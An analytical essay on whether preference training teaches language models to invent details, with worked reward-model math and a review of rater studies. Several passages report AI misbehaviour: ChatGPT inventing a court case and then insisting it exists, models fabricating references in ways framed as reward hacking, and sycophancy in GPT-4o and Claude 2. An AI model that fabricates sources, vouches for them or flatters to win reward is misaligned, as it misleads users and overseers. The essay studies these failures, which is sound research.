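# Does preference training teach language models to invent details?

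## How preference training works and what an invented detail is

Preference training is one of the steps developers use to turn a language model into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT. People, or other models standing in for them, compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones picked. Chat models also produce invented details, which are specific names, dates, numbers, quotations or references that are false and that the model has no basis for. One hypothesis is that preference training teaches models to invent these details. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that an invented reference looks as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not look it up. Most training pipelines do not check whether the references in an answer are real.

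A lawsuit in New York against the airline Avianca provides a well-documented example. Avianca argued that the suit came too late, and in early 2023 the plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents to show that bankruptcy proceedings had paused the deadline for suing. He asked ChatGPT, whose first answer was general and cited no cases. After he typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it produced some. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a docket number, a page in the Federal Reporter and a panel of three real appeals judges, one of whom sits on a different court. The judge in the lawsuit found that no such decision exists (Castel, 2023, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*). The docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and the Federal Reporter citation leads to *J.D. v. Azar*. When Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real,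 ChatGPT's answer was that it "does indeed exist" and could be found on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Courts now often see invented details. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court documents that contain AI hallucinations (the usual name for plausible falsehoods in a model's output). He had counted 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Even readers with a motive to check can miss the falsehoods. In a custody dispute over a dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases, the opposing firm repeated them in its own filings, and a judge signed an order that contained them (Los Angeles Times, *How a custody fight over an old dog*, 2026).

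Invented references are hard to identify, partly because no source lists the articles that don't exist. Emilia Marcyk, a reference librarian at Michigan State University, explained in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that she can only tell a patron where a real article should be and that it isn't there. Fake references can also contain real details. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) summarises an early test by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, many of them combining real authors with fictitious titles.

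### The stages of training

Training starts by producing a base model, which learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this model as a completion machine that continues the text of a question and may or may not answer it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model so that it normally continues a prompt by answering it. The standard public account of SFT and the later training stages is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts.

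For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the criteria conflicted, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness in the training labels, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

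OpenAI then fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the fitting minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. The formula has no term for truth. If a contractor preferred the answer with the invented case, fitting pushes that answer's score up exactly as it would for a real case. Truth gets in only when raters notice it and choose accordingly.

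The last stage needs no new human labels. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. No person has read these answers, and the reward model's only input is the prompt and the answer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

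Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the answer pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward with the model's own probability for an answer, relative to a reference model's probability for the same answer (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026).

AI judges now supply many of the labels too. For the model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers per prompt and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them, mostly for helpfulness or safety. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as the DPO pair. To limit a bias towards length, they threw out pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

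It is unclear how well such a judge can spot a fake reference from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to fill in missing references, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models fabricated references 78.6% and 89.2% of the time. Recognising a real paper is presumably easier than recalling one, so those figures do not apply directly to judging.

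### What counts as invented

A false detail is invented only if the model had no basis for it. An answer that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb is wrong, because he improved earlier designs, but many people repeat the claim, so a model has a basis for it, though a bad one. Huang and colleagues contrast such errors with fabrication. Their example of fabrication is an answer claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

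They also separate errors about the world from unfaithfulness to a supplied text, such as a summary that gives a different source for the Nile than the text does. The distinction matters for older results such as the hallucination rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported. That rate covers tasks like summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input, so it doesn't measure how often a model makes up court cases from memory.

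It is hard to establish from outside that a detail has "no basis." Naboulsi therefore uses questions that have no correct citation, after searching four databases to confirm that the work in question does not exist. Any citation in reply is then an invention. For other questions, Naboulsi counts a garbled reference that still points to the right work as an ordinary error, and a reference that identifies a different work as a fabrication.

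### Falsehood, wording, probability and abstention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, and only if known. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

People discussing hallucination often conflate four properties of an output like "3 July": whether it is false, how sure it sounds, how much probability the model assigns to it (say, 20%), and how readily the model would give no answer instead.

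- **False content.** If Kalai's birthday really were 3 July, the output would be true. Nothing in the model would differ.
- **Confident wording.** "Possibly 3 July" is just as false as "3 July", and the 20% behind it is the same. Only the hedge is new.
- **Probability.** Further training could raise the 20% to 95%. Someone who asks once may see the same two words as before, while someone who asks a hundred times will see them about 95 times instead of 20.
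- **Willingness to abstain.** Suppose the model now answers "I don't know" whenever its best answer has a probability below 10%. The birthday answer survives unaltered, and the change shows up only on other questions.

Raters can see how a claim is worded immediately, but they have to check it to learn whether it is false, and they never see the probability the model assigned to it. A study that finds blunter wording after preference training therefore has not shown that the model makes more false claims.

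When an answer is a bare date, the probability of its words is close to the probability of the claim. In a longer answer, the probability of the exact words can be much lower than that of the claim, because a model can phrase a well-known fact in dozens of ways and assign a small probability to each. Researchers therefore sometimes sample many answers and count how often they agree in meaning, or ask the model to state a percentage. The model generates that percentage as text, so training can change it without changing the underlying probabilities.

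### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers held at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

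$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 60 are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If those are its only answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.30.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If we add 100 answers given with 60% confidence, of which 90 are right, that group is underconfident by 0.30, but the ECE is still 0.30. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all 200 are in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero.

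A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model is accurate. A model that assigns 20% confidence to every answer and gets 20% right is perfectly calibrated but wrong four times out of five. Kalai and colleagues note something similar about their own measure of miscalibration, on which a model with no knowledge of language can get a perfect score of zero by giving every possible string the same probability.

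### Hallucination rates and their denominators

Studies calculate hallucination rates using different denominators. For example, two hypothetical models might receive the same 100 questions. Model A often declines but writes long answers when it does answer, while Model B always answers with a single claim.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions asked | 100 | 100 |
| Questions attempted | 40 | 100 |
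| Answers with a false claim | 12 | 20 |
| Claims made | 400 | 100 |
| False claims | 16 | 20 |
| **False answers per question asked** | **12%** | **20%** |
| **False answers per question attempted** | **30%** | **20%** |
| **False claims per claim made** | **4%** | **20%** |

Model A looks better per question asked, worse per question attempted, and far better per claim. A model can lower the first rate by declining questions, and one that declines everything has a rate of zero. The second rate ignores how often a model declines and counts a ten-claim answer with one false claim as a failure, so longer answers alone can raise it. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance.

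The reversal happens with real models. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. Of the responses in which it supplied a reference, 21.3% were fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% of all responses and declined fewer than 3%, so its fabrication rate when it supplied a reference cannot be much above 13.4%, which is lower than Opus 4.8's.

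Whether a study counts errors by whole reference or by detail matters just as much. Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only if its title matched no paper in four indexes. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses. But Sonnet 4.5 listed the authors correctly in only 28.7% of the references that could be scored, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. Across the models, the typical failure was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors, which a count of fabricated titles misses.

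## The argument that preference training pays for invention

The argument that preference training teaches models to invent details has four links:

1. Raters prefer answers that look complete, sound sure and cite sources.
2. Raters often can't tell whether the details in an answer are true.
3. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices picks up both their tastes and their blind spots.
4. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether or not their details are real.

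The argument depends on all of these premises. If raters love citations but look each one up, they will prefer the other answer to one that cites an invented court case, and training will discourage the invention. If raters never look anything up but are just as happy with "I don't know", inventing a case has no advantage over abstaining. Under DPO, the tuned model would have to learn the raters' preferences directly from the answer pairs.

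If the argument is right, a model should invent more details after preference training than before it, at least on questions where raters couldn't check the answer. An invented detail in a chat model's answer is weak evidence about preference training, because base models and SFT models invent details too.

### Versions of the argument

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, made much of this argument in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he pointed out that raters sometimes lack the information they need to verify a statement. He described RLHF as relying on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also noted that long answers usually mix true and false claims, and that a 100-line program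 might contain a single error. A rater who compares two such answers gives one verdict on everything in them.

A few months later, Schulman raised a more general version of this worry in the abstract of another lecture, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023). He described RLHF as a chain of approximations and warned that each one can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

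Schulman wasn't arguing against reinforcement learning, however. He partly blamed SFT, which can train a model to answer questions whose answers it never learned, and he saw reinforcement learning as the way to teach a model when to admit uncertainty. His complaint was about the reward. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* (2023), a survey of research on hallucination, reproduces the rewards he proposed instead:

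| Answer | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Correct, no hedge | +1 |
| Correct, hedged | +0.5 |
| Uninformative, such as "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | −2 |
| Wrong, no hedge | −4 |

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Stating it flatly earns $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 80%. Hedging earns $2.5p - 2$, half as much. With these numbers, hedging is never the best choice, because the model earns more by stating the answer flatly when $p$ is above 80% and by abstaining when it is below. The survey gives the numbers as an example of the design, so the ranking of the rewards probably matters more than their exact values. Whoever assigns these rewards has to know which answers are correct.

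Yoav Goldberg (2023), who works on natural language processing, started from the same lecture but made nearly the opposite prediction, that preference training would reduce invention. He expected made-up answers to score badly in the long run because they are usually wrong, so the model would learn to stick to what it knows or to abstain.

The two predictions differ because Goldberg assumed a scorer who can usually tell when an answer is wrong. That assumption is plausible for a question like "What is the capital of Australia?" but much less so for the docket number of an appeals court case, which a rater would have to look up in a legal database.

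Diogo Almeida, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, has suggested why a reward model might score an expression of doubt below a false answer. In a conference talk, *Jev CEO* (2026), he argued that a reward model can easily detect and penalise visible uncertainty, which gives the model being trained an incentive to sound confident. Phrases like "I'm not sure" vary little from question to question, so a reward model can learn from a modest number of comparisons that answers containing them tend to lose. False answers share no such wording, so to score *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* below a real case, a reward model would need some way to detect that *Varghese* doesn't exist.

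Almeida's example is a social media post in which someone sent ChatGPT an audio file of fart sound effects and asked for feedback on their music. ChatGPT treated it as an eerie atmospheric piece. The reply is at least as much flattery as invention, and Almeida offered no measurements. He also has a commercial interest in criticizing RLHF, since his company, TypeSafe, trains its models by a different method.

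*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) goes further, arguing that RLHF makes models bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. The paper argues that RLHF builds this indifference into models because human preferences reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which shows whether a statement is true.

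This is too strong, because raters can catch some falsehoods. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can mark down an answer that names Sydney. The argument's four links only require raters to miss enough falsehoods.

DeVilling's examples are also weaker evidence than they look. In one, a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM, then apologised when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. In another, a user asked a coding assistant for a function that used "the hypothetical library 'FastJSON'". The assistant wrote the function and added that the library was significantly faster than Python's standard module. It invented the speed claim, but the user had called the library hypothetical, so some of the rest was arguably what the user had asked for. Neither example includes a comparison with a model before preference training, and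 an SFT model might also have given a time for Tokyo.

DeVilling also cites a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues, in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies on quality and empathy. Nobody independently checked the replies for accuracy. So people can strongly prefer answers without knowing whether they are correct, which fits the argument. But the comparison doesn't show whether the preferred answers were less accurate.

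*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the argument to DPO and to AI judges, which it says tend to favour long answers and accept errors that are fluently written. If this is right, replacing human raters with models would not remove the problem.

### From preferences to probabilities

We can work out what the argument predicts in a simple case. The loss used to fit a reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of a rater's choice between two answers:

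$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so we can set the score of an abstention to 0 and measure everything else against it.

The gap reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer to the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. Suppose raters always prefer a correct answer to one with a wrong middle initial, and also always prefer it to one with an invented court ruling. The reward model can't learn from these comparisons that the invented ruling is the worse error. This was one of Schulman's objections to rewards based on rankings.

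The optimisation stage looks for answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before this stage, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution is

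$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_{\text{new}}$.)

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Goldberg raised a practical version of this problem, which is that reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it.

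Now suppose a user asks for a reference, and the model before preference training gives a correct one 20% of the time, gives an invented one 30% of the time and abstains 50% of the time. Raters can't tell the two references apart, so both score 1. The abstention scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Both references get multiplied by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and the abstention by 1:

| | Correct | Invented | Abstention |
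|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| After multiplying | 1.48 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| **New probability** | **35%** | **53%** | **12%** |

The scores in this example imply a fairly mild preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means that raters choose a reference over an abstention 73% of the time. Even so, inventions rise from 30% of questions to 53%.

But 60% of the references the model supplies after training are invented, the same share as before. The model abstains less but is no worse at recalling references. A study would therefore find a large increase in invention if it measured false answers per question asked, but none if it measured them per question attempted.

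The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. If we halve it to 0.25, inventions rise to 59% and abstentions fall to 2%. If we raise it to 2, inventions rise only to 37%, and the model still abstains 38% of the time.

It depends even more on whether raters notice anything. If we keep $\beta$ at 0.5 and the correct reference at a score of 1, then lowering the score of the invented reference has these effects:

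| Score of invented reference | Correct | Invented | Abstention |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| 0 | 65% | 13% | 22% |

I find the middle row surprising. A gap of 0.5 between the real reference and the fake one means raters pick the real one only 62% of the time, and they also choose the fake one over an abstention 62% of the time. Yet the probability of an invention falls slightly from its initial 30%, because the correct reference gains so much probability. In this example, raters who do somewhat better than chance are enough to stop preference training from increasing invention.

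### How often raters need to catch a false answer

The formula overstates how well training can separate real references from invented ones. It treats each prompt separately and assumes that training can raise the probability of the correct reference while lowering that of the invented one. On a new question, the model may be unable to distinguish the real reference from the other candidates, but it can still apply a policy learned in training about when to answer.

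The following illustration is about that policy. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let $q$ be the chance that raters catch a false answer. An answer that raters don't catch out earns $v$, whether it is true or false. A false answer that they do catch costs $L$, and an abstention earns 0. The average reward for answering is

$$p\,v + (1-p)\big[(1-q)\,v - q\,L\big] = v - (1-p)\,q\,(v+L)$$

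so answering beats abstaining when

$$p > 1 - \frac{v}{q\,(v+L)}$$

With $v = 1$ and $L = 2$, this gives:

| Chance that raters catch a false answer ($q$) | Answering pays when $p$ exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 |

If raters catch fewer than a third of false answers, the threshold falls below zero, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining even when the answer has no chance of being right. The same is true whenever $q$ is below $v/(v+L)$. If raters catch only one false answer in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward before abstaining can ever be the better choice. Schulman's −4 for an unhedged wrong answer gives the 80% threshold only if the scorer catches every false answer. If the scorer catches fewer than one in five and the false answers it misses earn +1, the same penalty never makes abstaining worthwhile.

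The illustration depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful:

- The model has some usable internal estimate of $p$.
- Raters never mistake a true answer for a false one.
- An uncaught false answer scores exactly as well as a true one.
- The model can only answer flatly or abstain, with no hedging in between.
- Training maximises the average reward, with no penalty for moving away from the old model.
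- $q$, $v$ and $L$ are the same for every question.

In ordinary preference training, nobody chooses $L$, the penalty for a detected falsehood. It depends on how raters rank an answer they know contains a falsehood against an abstention, and they may well prefer an otherwise excellent answer with one wrong date. If they do, a detected falsehood earns less reward than an undetected one but still more than abstaining, so abstaining isn't worthwhile however often raters detect falsehoods.

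I expect the last assumption on the list to fail most badly, because raters will catch wrong capitals far more often than wrong docket numbers. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong capitals and 5% of wrong docket numbers. With the same $v$ and $L$, the model should then answer a question about a capital only if it is at least 63% likely to be right, but answer every question about docket numbers. Preference training would make the model more careful about well-known facts and less careful about obscure ones. A test that averages over both kinds of question could miss the effect altogether.

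These calculations take the raters' tastes and blind spots as given. So does the more elaborate model in *Epistemic Traps* by Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), which borrows the concept of Berk-Nash rationalizability from economics. The concept applies to an agent that acts optimally on a mistaken picture of its environment and whose actions generate data that seem to confirm that picture. For example, a model that treats approval as a sign of accuracy may flatter users, receive approval for it, and so keep flattering them.

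Xu and colleagues derive this result for flattery by assuming that the model represents human preferences inaccurately and that the preference data or the reward model gives imperfect or biased feedback. Their account of hallucination has the same form and assumes a reward model that favours fluent falsehoods. The mathematics shows what could follow if reward models have that bias, but it can't be evidence that they do, because it assumes the bias.

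### What would break each link

The argument assumes that raters prefer confident or sourced answers to hedged or unsourced ones. Researchers could test this by showing raters pairs of answers with identical facts. If raters chose the hedged or unsourced version about as often as the other, the argument would fail. The facts have to be identical because an answer with more citations may actually be better. Raters would also have to compare answers with abstentions, because someone can prefer "3 July" to "possibly 3 July" and still prefer "I don't know" to both.

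**Raters' blind spots.** To test whether raters notice invented details, researchers can change a real detail into a false one, leave everything else alone and see which version raters choose. The raters should have the same time limits and tools as the people who label training data. A success rate of 50% means that they can't tell the difference. If they reliably reject false names, numbers and references, including obscure ones, this step of the argument fails. The worked example suggests that even a modest advantage over chance might be enough to make it fail, if the model can use that advantage.

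**What the reward model learns.** Researchers can feed the same altered pairs to a reward model and compare the scores. This step of the argument fails if the model scores true details clearly higher than false ones, or if it doesn't penalise warranted hedges and abstentions. This could happen even with mediocre raters. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text, and it might generalise from the few falsehoods that raters catch to the many that they miss. It could also average out raters' random mistakes, though not a bias that most of them share.

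**The effect of optimisation.** The last step of the argument fails if a model invents no more after preference training than before, on questions where the reward model favours inventions. A strong KL penalty or a short training run could cause this. Testing it requires comparing the same model before and after training, and counting false answers both per question asked and per question attempted.

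Optimisation can push a released model towards the wrong target. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, this signal overpowered the primary rewards, and the model became so flattering that it replied to a user who claimed to be God with "That's incredibly powerful." The new model did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in A/B tests, although some expert testers thought it felt off. OpenAI's release process did not test for flattery. The episode supports the claim that models move towards whatever scores well, but in this case the reward favoured agreement with the user, and training might not reward invented references in the same way.

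## How human raters respond to confidence and detail

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied four datasets of paired answers that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, used to train a reward model. They counted hedges and intensifiers (phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain") in the preferred and the rejected answers:

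| | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| With a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| With an intensifier | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and intensifiers were both more common in the rejected answers. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than intensified ones. They chose plain answers 9% more often than intensified ones.

These differences are small, and wording may not explain all of them. If raters ranked the three styles on a single scale, plain answers should beat hedged ones by roughly 17%, the sum of the other two gaps, rather than 9%. The answers in a pair also differ in content, and the hedged ones may be worse. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine chat models, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the intensified ones 53%, so a rater who rejected a hedged answer may have been rejecting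 a wrong one. One of the four datasets is called "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", so people may not have made the choices in it.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that emphatic certainty adds so little because a plain "It's" already sounds sure. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from a fictional AI agent. Participants could rely on the agent or choose to look the answer up later. They relied on it 89% of the time when the reply began with an intensifier, 86% when it began plainly and 10% when it began with a hedge. Even "I think it's" persuaded only 44% of them.

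People can use hedges well, though. In a version with feedback after every question, Marvin hedged only when it was wrong, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. So if raters do mark hedges down, they are penalizing something that helps users.

### What a dislike of hedges changes

Zhou and colleagues' results are better explained by raters disliking answers that sound unsure than by raters liking answers that sound sure, though the argument that preference training rewards invention usually assumes the latter. If so, raters would score "3 July" at least as highly as "I'm certain it's 3 July", and both above "possibly 3 July". A model could then score well without expressing certainty, and removing every "certainly" from the training data would do little to discourage invention.

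Raters who dislike hedges encourage invention only if they mark down abstentions too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found some evidence that raters do. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 answers from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request predicted the largest drop in the quality score of any error type, and factual errors predicted a much smaller drop.

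This suggests that raters penalise abstaining, but the requests were for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A refusal to summarise an article included in the prompt is annoying. Raters may be more forgiving of "I don't know" in reply to a question about a docket number.

Other data suggest that raters do like a confident tone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including how authoritative, truthful and polite they were. They used these features to predict which answer raters chose, and were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted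 their choices even better.

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding, because an answer can sound authoritative without phrases like "I'm certain". Sharma and colleagues also told GPT-4 in their definition that authoritative answers may lack nuance, so the feature partly captures missing hedges.

Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred, which is evidence against the argument. But GPT-4 labeled which answer was more truthful, and it may have missed the same invented details that the raters missed. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%.

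### From raters' choices to a model's wording

The reward model that OpenAssistant trained on the four datasets penalized hedges much more than the raters' choices would suggest. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals, paired with the same kinds of opening words. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, intensifiers 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings means that a plain one beats a hedged one 99.7% of the time.

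Part of this gap could reflect a real preference. The answers in the training pairs differed in many ways, which would make the effect of a hedge look smaller in the raw counts. But the test replies stopped before naming a capital, and a reward model trained on complete answers may score incomplete ones erratically.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training, using prompts that mostly asked the model to express how certain it was. The GPT-3 base model and its SFT successor produced more hedges than intensifiers, while the RLHF version produced more intensifiers than hedges. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both SFT and RLHF. Only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from SFT, so the evidence that RLHF caused the reversal comes largely from one pair of models.

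The prompts probably explain why RLHF would favour intensifiers when raters don't. A model that has to comment on its certainty can't easily give a plain answer, which leaves hedges and intensifiers, and the reward model penalises intensifiers less. Without such a prompt, only 5% of the nine chat models' answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. The smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant were exceptions, using more hedges than intensifiers even when prompted.

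Hosking and colleagues have weaker evidence about RLHF. Crowdworkers rated Llama 2 13B Chat as more assertive than other models whose answers were of similar quality, such as Cohere's Command 52B. Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, whereas Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without it. Hosking and colleagues call this "preliminary evidence" because the two models' training isn't directly comparable. They suggest repeating the test with equivalent base models.

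### Length and detail

Raters also like longer answers, up to a point. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Longer answers may be more useful, so this doesn't show that raters reward length for its own sake.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and varying the explanation. They showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Others came with a short explanation of about 24 to 34 words or a long one of about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

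Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the probability that a participant rated a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people who ranked answers side by side trusted the ones with explanations more. When people rated each answer separately, the difference disappeared, and the average score was close to 4 out of 5 with or without an explanation. The study measured trust, which is not quite the same as preference. But preference training also relies on side-by-side comparisons, so it can reward explanations even though they barely affect people's ratings of answers read one at a time.

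### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Raters can even favor detail over truth. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as "the sun is yellow when viewed from space", and had a model write a persuasive paragraph in support of each. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, so each paragraph replied to a user who had just stated the misconception.

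The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, scored the false paragraph above a one-line correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it above the false paragraph. But for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, it still scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time.

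Five crowdworkers judged each pair of a false paragraph and an explained correction. The researchers told them not to check outside sources. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They instructed the model to deceive, then used another reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 false paragraphs for each misconception. They don't describe selecting the corrections this way. They also warn that some of the "misconceptions" may be true.

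The result for one-line corrections may be the most relevant to invented details. "I don't know" is as short as "I don't think that's right" and gives the user as little information. If a reward model scores a detailed falsehood above a one-line correction 95% of the time, it may well score a detailed invented court case above "I don't know", though Sharma and colleagues didn't test this.

They tested what happens when a model optimises against this reward model, and the results were mixed. One method was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N from 1 to 32 made the selected answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat misattributions and to slant its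 feedback towards what the user liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic when the run began, so earlier training had contributed too.

Sharma and colleagues also applied best-of-N sampling to a model instructed to be sycophantic, using a reward model to choose among its answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer chosen from 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which took a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have cut this to about 25%, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

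### How many errors raters notice

Hosking and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They added hidden instructions to the prompts of five models. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two more asked for very simple or very technical language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 for each type of error. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers with a factual error:

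| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported | Researchers found | Reported ÷ found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

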